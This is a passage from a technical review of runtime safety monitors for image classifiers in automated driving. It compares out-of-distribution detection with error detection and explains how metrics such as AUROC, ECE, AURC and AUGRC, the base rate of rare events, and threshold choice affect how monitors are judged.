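Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong outputs before they spread through the system. In their view, researchers adopted OOD detection as a proxy for this because they believed that a network's knowledge matches the contents of its training data. A proxy is useful when the real target is hard to measure, but wrong outputs are easy to identify in testing because the test images have labels.

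The proxy also lacks a clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and recorded how often a standard network classified them correctly:

| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.937 | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.379 |

This series has no clear point at which the images become OOD. At factor 2, the network gets 804 of every 1,000 images right. If researchers label these images OOD, an ideal OOD monitor rejects all 1,000 and raises 804 false alarms. If they label them in-distribution, the ideal monitor accepts all 1,000 and misses 196 errors.

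Published studies differ on which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some treat all images with changed conditions as in-distribution, while others treat them all as OOD. More recent studies sort the images individually, in one case by whether the model's prediction is right. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, reports that most work reserves the term OOD for changes of meaning, such as a new class of object. It also offers a broader definition that covers any input to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" make the boundary a matter of choice.

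Even treating the matching test set as in-distribution is only a convention. Guérin and colleagues cite a mathematical study which found that, in data with very many dimensions, such as images, new examples almost never lie within the region spanned by the training examples. Strictly, only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

Guérin and colleagues consider one unambiguous definition, in which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.75, the images at factor 2 would be in-distribution and those at factor 3 would be OOD. Like a distribution-shift detector, this definition could be used to detect a decline across a fleet, but not to decide whether to reject a single frame.

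Even a perfect boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs would not separate correct outputs from wrong ones. Networks often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly, and rejecting those inputs reduces availability. Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs, which an OOD monitor is designed to accept. The pedestrian behind the parcel trolley could be such a case, since the training data may well contain many pedestrians, kerbs and trolleys.

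### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how much these mismatches matter using three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a collection of house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained classes absent from the network's training data, three contained test images altered by brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to cause wrong outputs. This gave 27 OOD sets, which they tested with two network architectures for a total of 54 scenarios.

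The researchers knew which images came from which set, so they simulated a detector that rejects every OOD image and accepts every familiar one. They measured its recall, the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and its precision, the share of its rejections that are wrong outputs. For unknown classes, precision was always 1 because every output for such an image is wrong. But the median recall over those 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector accepted more than 7% of the wrong outputs. For altered images and attacks, recall was even lower, and precision also dropped considerably.

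The brightness figures show where such losses come from. On a set of 1,000 original images and the same 1,000 at factor 3, the perfect OOD detector would reject all the brightened images, catching 448 errors and raising 552 false alarms. It would accept all the originals, including 63 errors. Its recall would be 448/511, or 88%, and its precision 45%.

Recall also depends on the share of test images that are unfamiliar, so the figure of 0.93 is hard to apply to real roads. Suppose a network gets 6% of familiar images wrong and every image of an unknown class wrong. If half of 1,000 images show unknown classes, the perfect OOD detector catches 500 of 530 errors, or 94%. If only 10 do, it catches 10 of about 69, or 14%. Unknown objects are probably much rarer in traffic than in these test sets, so a detector that finds only them would catch a smaller share of all errors, though it might still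 catch some of the worst.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. They tested the largest softmax score and an energy score computed from all the logits, each with and without ReAct, which clips unusually high activations. The other two were the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which encloses the training activations in boxes and rejects whatever falls outside. For each monitor that needed a threshold, they chose the one that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires knowing the correct answers, so the results show these monitors at their best.

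The researchers tested whether one monitor in each pair consistently beat the other across the 54 scenarios. They did this once with unfamiliar images as the target and once with wrong outputs, and the results differed. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for wrong outputs but not for unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was clearest when the target was wrong outputs.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that the monitor that best detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is not always the best at detecting errors. They don't count how often the same monitor is best at both, so their experiment shows that the rankings can differ, but not how much error detection an engineer would lose by relying on the OOD ranking. None of their datasets contains road scenes.

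The choice of target also affects how engineers should build a monitor. Most monitors learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the network misclassifies. The ResNet-34 in this study misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but a box monitor is sensitive to even one outlier. If an activation lies between 4 and 6 for every correctly classified cat but reaches 11 for one misclassified cat, the box stretches from 4 to 11, and the monitor will accept a later input with a value of 9.

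When the researchers removed the misclassified images before fitting Outside-the-Box, its mean recall for wrong outputs rose from 0.75 to 0.77, meaning it caught two more of every hundred errors. Mean precision still rounded to 0.68, although a statistical test found a slight but consistent decline. The researchers tried this only on Outside-the-Box, because it needs no threshold, so it is unknown whether other monitors would benefit as much.

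### Good at one task and poor at the other

A much larger study has since shown how far the two abilities can diverge. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 OOD detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently on ImageNet photographs. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad input as more suspicious than a random good one, so that 50% is no better than guessing. For three detectors, they report these values in per cent:

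| Detector | Unfamiliar images against familiar ones the network got right | Unfamiliar images against familiar ones it got wrong | Wrong against right outputs, familiar images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Distance to nearest training examples (KNN) | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM (activation statistics from many layers) | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

GRAM came second of the 21 in the average OOD ranking, and the softmax score was in the lower ranks. But on familiar images, GRAM could not tell right outputs from wrong ones, while the softmax score did so fairly well. An engineer who chose GRAM for its rank would get a monitor that might flag an unfamiliar object but would do no better than chance at detecting a misclassified pedestrian in a familiar image.

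The middle column shows how OOD scoring penalises error detection. When the network misclassifies a familiar image, its softmax score often drops, and the monitor flags the image. A safety engineer wants that flag, but an OOD benchmark scores it as a false alarm because the image is familiar. Krumpl and colleagues consider it a strength if a detector's scores do not depend on whether the classification is right. This is reasonable for detecting new kinds of objects, but it is the opposite of what Guérin and colleagues ask for.

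*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods optimised to detect out-of-distribution inputs generally did worse at detecting failures.

An opposing criticism is that many OOD detectors also fail to detect OOD inputs properly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, extend the argument about the cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an aeroplane. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

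Softmax scores have a different weakness, because they measure doubt about which known label to assign. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes a network uncertain even though the image is familiar. When Li, Lu and colleagues tested whether score-based methods could tell such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. An image with both the trolley and the pedestrian would pose the same problem for an OOD detector, although the uncertainty would be useful to an error monitor.

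*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a simple test of whether detectors recognise unfamiliarity at all. Every image is unfamiliar to an untrained network with random weights, so a detector attached to one should do no better than chance. Some detectors still picked out certain kinds of corrupted images. Part of their apparent ability to recognise images unlike the training data may therefore be a reaction to blur or noise itself.

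### What OOD detection still offers

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful, even though these results count against treating an OOD score as a measure of safety. A horse on the road fits none of the three classes in the pedestrian example, so any label the network chooses is wrong, and the monitor must reject it under both definitions. For unknown classes, OOD detection is one part of error detection, and it covers errors that a test set made only of familiar images can't contain. Guérin and colleagues accept this and recommend adding OOD images to tests of error detection, which they say researchers rarely do.

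Some changed conditions also make an image impossible to classify. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a model should not try to generalise to such images, and that a detector should discard them even though the set of classes has not changed. In driving, for example, mud on the camera lens could completely hide a pedestrian. The test image may still be labelled "pedestrian", and a network that happens to guess this label is counted as correct.

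The out-of-model-scope boundary is only as clear as the correct answer Ω(x), which weakens the claim that the boundary is unambiguous. Guérin and colleagues themselves ask whether one of their brightest images still shows a dog. For object detectors, the boundary also depends on the IoU that researchers require, which Dario and colleagues set at 0.7 for runways.

Rewarding monitors for rejecting mildly changed inputs can do harm. Li, Lu and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to make uncertain predictions on sample outliers. It improved the detection of most unknown classes but lowered accuracy under changed conditions by more than 10%. If a benchmark rewards monitors for rejecting every snowy image, developers could improve their scores with networks that are less accurate in snow. The researchers therefore want developers to decide in advance which changes a network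 should handle and which it should flag.

OOD detection is also a suitable test for detectors that do not use the network. If engineers replace the network, such a detector may catch a different share of errors, but its OOD results remain valid as long as the training data stay the same.

*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes such a separate check. If an object detector reports a potted plant, a second model, SAM3, searches the same image for potted plants. If SAM3 finds none at that spot, the system rejects the detection. The second model can add errors. In one example, SAM3 failed to find a chair, so the system flagged a familiar object as unknown. According to the paper, unknown objects are only one cause of detection errors.

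Separation can also help when a disturbance disrupts the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues added noise, blur, fog and brightness changes to runway images in an experiment that also combined ODD, OOD and out-of-model-scope monitors. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. A monitor of its internal values caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. A simple check of image properties such as brightness and edges caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% that the network got right. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for such images because the images are rare in practice. That reasoning is harder to defend for road cars, which regularly drive in fog.

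Leaving the ODD matters even when the network's outputs are correct. Hodge and colleagues explain that claims about a system's safety hold only for the conditions in its ODD. Suppose engineers approved a motorway function for dry and wet roads, and the car enters a snowstorm. The network may recognise every lane and vehicle correctly, so an error monitor has nothing to reject. The car still needs to hand over or slow down, because its tests did not cover snow and its braking distance has changed. An ODD monitor can often detect this with explicit rules and other sensors, such as a thermometer or satellite positioning. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules.

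### Scoring both on one test set

If a monitor must handle both errors on familiar images and unknown objects, a benchmark can mix the two in one test set and count every wrong output the monitor accepts as a miss. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor this way, whether or not the images are familiar.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely error. The system accepts an output only if both scores pass their thresholds. An acceptance counts as a success if the image is familiar and the label is right. The paper then searches for the pair of thresholds with the highest F1 score, which here combines the share of accepted outputs that are successes with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly.

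On CIFAR-100 mixed with very different images, such as handwritten digits, the largest softmax score alone reached 57.03 out of 100. Adding GRAM as a second score raised this to 59.16, the largest gain of any method tested there, so a detector that is useless for finding errors on familiar images can still complement one that finds them. But GRAM added nothing on ImageNet with another network. When the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, no second score helped much, and the best result on CIFAR-100 rose only from 67.42 to 67.67.

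These gains are partly built into the method. A second threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing, so the best pair can never do worse than the best single threshold on the same images. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also chose the thresholds on one mixture of images and tested them on another, with a different kind of unfamiliar image. The softmax score alone then reached 24.4, ReAct alone 24.9 and the two together 26.0. The combination would have reached 31.9 if the thresholds had been chosen on the test images. Not knowing which unfamiliar images would come thus lowered the result by 5.9 points in this test, several times the gain from adding a second score.

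## What do the usual scores measure, and what do they hide?

Most papers report measures that summarise a monitor's performance over all thresholds, which defers the choice of one. AUROC is the most common. Other measures use a single point on the ROC curve, compare confidence with accuracy, or track the errors that remain as the monitor rejects more cases. These measures can rank two monitors differently, even on the same network outputs.

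### Two monitors and ten outputs

In an invented example, a network produces ten outputs, eight right and two wrong. Each of two monitors gives every output a confidence score between 0 and 1. The table lists each monitor's scores from highest to lowest, with the two wrong outputs in bold.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | **0.97** | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | **0.50** |
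| Monitor 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | **0.82** | 0.81 | **0.78** | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the share of pairs of one bad and one good input that the monitor puts in the right order. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts ties as one half. The two errors and eight right outputs here form 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. Monitor 1 scores two right outputs above its first error and all eight above its second, which gives 10/16 = 0.625. Monitor 2 gets 9/16 = 0.563. Only the order matters, so halving every score would change neither value.

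The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) also depends on order, but it uses precision, the share of alarms that flag real errors. Monitor 1 catches the two errors with its first and eighth alarms, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/8)/2 = 0.625. Monitor 2 catches them with its fourth and sixth alarms and gets (1/4 + 2/6)/2 = 0.292. On a large test set, random scores would get about 0.2, the share of outputs that are wrong.

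FPR95 describes a monitor at a single threshold. If wrong outputs are the positive class, the monitor must catch 95% of them, which here means catching both. To do that, Monitor 1 has to reject every output scored 0.97 or lower, including six of the eight right outputs, so its FPR95 is 75%. Monitor 2 rejects four right outputs, so its FPR95 is 50%. If right outputs are the positive class, the monitor must accept all eight of them. Monitor 1 then also accepts one of the two errors (50%) and Monitor 2 accepts both (100%), which reverses their ranking.

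Papers differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar images count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, treats familiar images as positive. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports that other papers treat unfamiliar images as positive and that some never state their choice. An engineer who copies FPR95 values from two papers into one table may therefore be comparing false alarms with missed unfamiliar images.

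### Confidence that matches accuracy

Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores how well a monitor separates right from wrong. Researchers sort the outputs into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b of the N outputs fall into bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are right and conf_b is their average confidence. With bins of width 0.1, Monitor 1 has nine outputs in the top bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.89, and one wrong output at 0.50. Its ECE is 0.105. Monitor 2 gets 0.004, which is almost perfect. A monitor that gave every output a score of 0.8 would get exactly 0, and no threshold could make it catch one error without rejecting everything.

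ECE also depends on the bins. Halving their width raises Monitor 2's ECE from 0.004 to 0.164, even though its scores are the same. The effect is exaggerated here because the example has only ten outputs, but it also occurs in real test sets. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites several studies that found binned estimates biased and sensitive to the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that ECE falls as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same, so ECE values from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

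A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives the best expected result to a model that states the true probabilities. For a monitor, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and Monitor 1 gets 0.122 while Monitor 2 gets 0.161. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) explains that the score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, which reflects how well the confidence scores separate the cases. Monitor 2 does badly despite its calibration because its confidence scores separate the cases so poorly that the constant score of 0.8 would do about as well, at 0.160.

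Log loss, another proper scoring rule, is −ln of the probability that the monitor assigned to what actually happened. Monitor 1's error at 0.97 confidence has a loss of −ln(0.03) ≈ 3.5, and the loss for an error grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. Both rules apply only to probabilities, so a Mahalanobis distance of 9 has to be converted into a probability before either rule can be used.

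### Errors that remain as coverage grows

Coverage is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. To draw the risk-coverage curve, researchers accept the outputs one by one, from most to least confident. Monitor 1's first two outputs are right, so its risk starts at 0. The third is wrong, so the risk rises to 1/3, then falls to 1/4, 1/5 and so on. When the monitor accepts everything, the risk is 2/10 because two of the ten outputs are wrong. The average of the ten risk values is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

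| Measure | What it reflects | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Ranking | 0.625 | 0.563 | Monitor 1 |
| AUPR, errors positive | Ranking and how common errors are | 0.625 | 0.292 | Monitor 1 |
| FPR95, errors positive | Ranking at one threshold | 75% | 50% | Monitor 2 |
| FPR95, right outputs positive | Ranking at one threshold | 50% | 100% | Monitor 1 |
| ECE | Calibration | 0.105 | 0.004 | Monitor 2 |
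| Brier score | Ranking and calibration | 0.122 | 0.161 | Monitor 1 |
| AURC | Ranking and the network's accuracy | 0.153 | 0.132 | Monitor 2 |

Monitor 1 isolates one error completely but is badly wrong about the other. It suits an engineer who can tolerate very few interruptions, because rejecting one output in ten halves the errors without a false alarm. Monitor 2 suits an engineer who has to catch both errors. An average over all thresholds can't show which monitor is better, because that depends on how the engineer will use it.

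### How a change of metric reordered the methods

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) objects to AUROC for another reason. A mechanism that makes the network worse can get a higher AUROC if the errors it adds are easy to detect. The paper recommends AURC because it falls both when the network makes fewer errors and when the monitor ranks them better.

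They then tested methods from four research communities on six image collections, which included wildlife photographs and tissue samples but no road scenes. ConfidNet, a learned-confidence method, had a higher AUROC than the softmax score averaged over Monte Carlo dropout passes on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its developers had claimed. But dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both. Multiplied by 1,000, its AURC was 67.0 on CIFAR-100 and 5.23 on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.7 and 5.32 for ConfidNet. Dropout had made the classifier more accurate, which outweighed ConfidNet's better ranking of the remaining errors.

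No method from the literature consistently beat the plain softmax scores, with or without dropout, across all test conditions. OOD methods such as the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance did best on new classes very unlike the training data. They lost most of that advantage on new classes that resembled the training data, and the softmax scores were clearly better under changed conditions such as blur.

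Even the softmax result depended on numerical precision, which few papers mention. A computer that works with 32-bit numbers rounds the softmax score to exactly 1 whether one logit leads the others by 18 or by 25, so the monitor cannot distinguish these outputs. With a vision transformer (a recent network type) on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit and 69.3% with 16-bit. Car computers often use low precision to save time, so a softmax monitor could do worse in the car than in the laboratory for this reason alone.

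Two years later, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included three of the same researchers, showed that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. Selective risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted outputs. At low coverage few outputs are accepted, so a single confident error raises the risk sharply. The one error at confidence 0.97 accounts for 0.143 of Monitor 1's AURC of 0.153. In a ranking of 1,000 outputs, an error at the most confident position adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle.

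They proposed dividing by all outputs instead. For one threshold, this gives the remaining error rate that safety researchers also use. If a monitor accepts only 3 of 1,000 outputs and one of them is wrong, the selective risk is 33%, but the new "generalised risk" is 0.1%. Averaged over all coverages, it becomes the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which satisfies

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

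where acc is the network's accuracy. It is half the chance that, of two randomly drawn outputs, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Monitor 1 gets 0.08 and Monitor 2 gets 0.09, so the order flips back. The formula also shows that this must happen: if two monitors watch the same unchanged network, AUGRC always ranks them as AUROC does. It adds information only when the mechanisms change the network's accuracy.

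Traub and colleagues repeated the earlier benchmark with 13 scoring methods. On five of the six datasets, the top three methods by AUGRC differed from the top three by AURC, either in which methods were included or in their order. Resampling the test images 500 times showed that these differences were not due to chance in which images were chosen. On CIFAR-10, AURC gave one method a better score than another, even though the second had a more accurate classifier and ranked errors better. This result came from a few confident errors, out of 446 errors in total, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

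Once the threshold is fixed, missing a pedestrian does the same harm at a confidence of 0.97 as at 0.99. A safety engineer might still want confident errors to count for more, because no usable threshold catches them. But the extra weight AURC gives them comes from thresholds at which the monitor rejects nearly everything, and nobody would drive with those. AUGRC includes those thresholds too, though with less weight. When an application rules out some coverages, Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant range.

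Later work has not settled on one measure. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports both AURC and AUGRC, and names groups of statistically tied methods instead of single winners. Li and colleagues based their two-threshold measure on AURC.

*UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, raises a different objection to AURC. The score depends only on where errors fall in the ranking, so it doesn't account for some errors being more serious than others, and ranking by seriousness can reverse the order AURC gives. AUGRC has the same limit if every error counts as 1, but it allows other values. A benchmark for cars could therefore count a missed pedestrian at 15 metres more heavily than one at 150 metres, provided someone sets the weights.

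### One unfamiliar frame in 10,000

Test sets usually contain many errors or unfamiliar inputs, whereas real traffic may contain few. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is OOD, and a monitor catches 95% of these frames but raises a false alarm on 5% of the ordinary ones. Most papers would call that a good detector. In a million frames, it produces these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 OOD frames | 95 | 5 |
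| 999,900 ordinary frames | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. If the monitor judged each frame separately, at 30 frames a second it would raise about 1.5 false alarms a second, or 5,400 in an hour that contained only about 11 OOD frames. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to roughly 0.01%.

Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000 for software that detects intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most detectors in that field still raise false alarms on about one event in a hundred, and that very few get the rate down to one in a thousand.

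AUROC can't reveal the problem, because it compares good and bad inputs in pairs, however many there are of each. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that AUROC stays the same when bad inputs become rarer, while AUPR changes. Researchers often recommend AUPR for rare events for this reason, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that it is generally better. They show that it can favour improvements in groups where the positive class is more frequent. For instance, if a network makes most of its errors at night, AUPR might score a monitor that improves at night above one that improves equally by day.

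AUPR from a test set that is half unfamiliar images also says little about a road where such images are rare. It is safer to report the detection rate and the false alarm rate at a stated threshold and compute the precision for the expected share π of bad inputs:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The weak point is the value of π, because one in 10,000 is an assumption and nobody can measure how often unforeseen objects appear. The result looks better if the monitor is meant to catch wrong outputs, which are more common. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a traffic sign monitor that raised alarms on 4.58% of familiar images, and 54.54% of those alarms were real errors. At 30 frames a second, that rate would still produce more than one alarm a second.

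### What filtering over time changes

The simplest filter raises an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. If the frames were independent, a 5% false alarm rate per frame would make the chance of three in a row 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The camera would then raise one false alarm every four to five minutes instead of 1.5 a second. At a 95% detection rate, an object in view for a whole second would still almost certainly trigger the filter.

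However, consecutive frames are far from independent. A patch of glare that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next twenty, and the filter lets that alarm through. The filter removes flicker but not lasting mistakes, such as objects that the monitor misses in every frame. It also delays alerts. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) describes a system that monitors drivers instead of the road and uses about one second of agreement before an alert. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that second.

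A monitor with hysteresis uses two thresholds. It switches to "unsafe" when its score crosses one and switches back only when the score crosses the other, so small fluctuations between them don't change its output. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses hysteresis in a monitor for situations such as a stopped school bus, because the monitor's score can fluctuate near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

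AUROC can hide differences at the thresholds a safety engineer would consider. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor trained to recognise when a lidar detector has missed an object. Computing its score from four frames instead of one raised AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704, but at a threshold that caught 95% of the frames with a missed object, the false alarm rate fell from 81.8% to 75.9%. Both rates are too high for use in a car. With a fuller set of features and windows of two to eight frames, AUROC stayed between 0.692 and 0.697, while the false alarm rate at 95% detection ranged from 77.4% to 82.7%.

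A detector can also have a high AUROC because its scores change over time, even when nothing has gone wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* reports an AUROC of 0.812 for one detector on simulated moon landings without any disturbance. The researchers had labelled the later part of each flight as if a disturbance had begun, and the detector's scores evidently changed as a flight went on. When they compared scores from matching moments, its overall AUROC in the benchmark was 0.539, close to guessing. A drive from a quiet suburb into a busy city could mislead researchers in the same way.

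Counting events instead of frames gives figures that a driver would recognise. *MarMot* (2023), a study of driving monitors, counts at most one alarm per recording because the first alarm may already trigger a response. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets each monitor's threshold to allow between one false alarm every two minutes and two a minute, then compares the shares of collision episodes the monitors detect. According to the paper, its test set of 50 minutes of driving is too short to measure a rate fit for real use, such as one false alarm an hour. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take at least three hours of driving, even with no false alarms.

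### The threshold that a deployed monitor needs

A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists for that test set, but it doesn't show engineers how to find it or whether it works for other inputs. That matters in a car, which has only one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that researchers commonly evaluate each OOD dataset separately, so even FPR95 may use a different threshold for each one.

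They tested ODIN and SNGP, a network whose final layer approximates a Gaussian process and so takes distance from the training data into account. Both networks learned from CIFAR-10. For each, the researchers fixed one threshold that rejected 5% of familiar images and counted the unfamiliar images that got through:

| Unfamiliar images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
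| Tiny ImageNet (mixed objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

ODIN missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of 89.9%. The researchers also propose a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the false positive and false negative rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Monitors do better on AUTC when their scores leave a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so that a slightly misplaced threshold causes few extra errors. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP does better than ODIN on AUTC, although ODIN has the higher AUROC. The drawback, which the researchers acknowledge, is that rescaling the scores changes AUTC. Squaring every score, for example, would change AUTC without changing any decision the monitor could make.

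Engineers have to choose the threshold before they know what the car will meet. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* tests how much that matters. The researchers took four of the monitors that Guérin and colleagues had compared (the largest softmax score, an energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) and attached them to two networks for each of the same three datasets, which made 24 combinations. Each had to reject wrong outputs under nine threats, again divided equally between new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. The researchers tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

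- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat to come
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine

The researchers first chose the threshold with the best F1 score, but in 116 of 864 runs the monitor then rejected every test image. If 90% of the tuning images are errors, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 score of 0.95. To fix this, the researchers tried balancing the tuning set by repeating images from the smaller class. They also tried replacing F1 with the g-mean, √(recall × specificity), which is 0 when the monitor rejects everything because specificity is the share of correct outputs that it accepts.

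Monitors performed best when they were tuned on familiar images and the same threat they were later tested on. Most published evaluations either assume the threat is known in advance or use AUROC, which avoids the question, so they probably overstate how well monitors handle unforeseen threats. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set did not make up for leaving out the tested one. Once those eight were included, adding the tested threat made no significant difference because it contributed too small a share of the examples.

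For engineers who don't know the threat, the study recommends tuning on familiar images alone with the g-mean. This did better on the g-mean than the best version tuned with generic threats, and the two were statistically equal on F1. It also gave a better balance than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct outputs. Tuning with balanced F1 instead caught more errors but raised more false alarms, so choosing between the two measures means choosing between safety and availability. The comparison uses average ranks, which don't show how many more errors a poor threshold lets through. All the images were small photographs, and the study leaves open whether a narrower group of related threats, such as several kinds of bad weather, would help more than a random mixture.

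Some methods set the threshold to keep an error rate below a limit. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) presents a method for limiting either false alarms or missed failures to 5%, but it could not strongly limit both at once. In the paper's test, the version meant to limit missed failures exceeded its limit. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) sets a limit on missed detections over a whole journey instead of a single frame. Its basic calculation assumes that new journeys follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, and an unforeseen threat breaks that assumption.

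## How can safety benefit, remaining hazard and lost availability be measured?

Once engineers set a monitor's threshold, they can count the wrong outputs that still reach the planner and the correct outputs that the monitor blocks. The simplest safety metrics divide these counts by the number of inputs. Others estimate harm and lost driving time instead, and can rank the same monitors differently.

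### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, call an output certain if its confidence is above the threshold and uncertain otherwise. For N inputs, they define

remaining error rate = (certain and wrong outputs) / N

remaining accuracy rate = (certain and right outputs) / N

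In the opening example of 1,000 outputs, the monitor accepted 10 wrong and 890 right ones, so the rates are 1% and 89%. Without the monitor, they would be 5% and 95%. The two rates add up to the coverage, which is 90% with the monitor. The car uses its fallback for the other 10% of inputs.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that both rates depend on the assumption that the system has a safe backup for uncertain outputs, such as slowing down and stopping. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, suggest a similar fallback, stopping the car at the side of the street. That option may not exist on a motorway bridge without a hard shoulder, but every rejection there would still count as harmless in the remaining error rate.

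### The comparison of 2020

Henne and colleagues compared five methods: the softmax score, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, ensembles of seven networks, learned confidence and evidential networks. They used three image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each method they raised the threshold from 0 to just below 1 in steps of 0.005 and plotted remaining accuracy against remaining error.

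Deep ensembles had the best trade-off on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, they could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% if the remaining accuracy rate dropped to 75%. At that setting, the monitor rejects 23 of every 100 images, of which about 10 are errors and 13 are false alarms. Learned confidence came second on CIFAR-10, but it was poorly calibrated because it often gave correct outputs low confidence.

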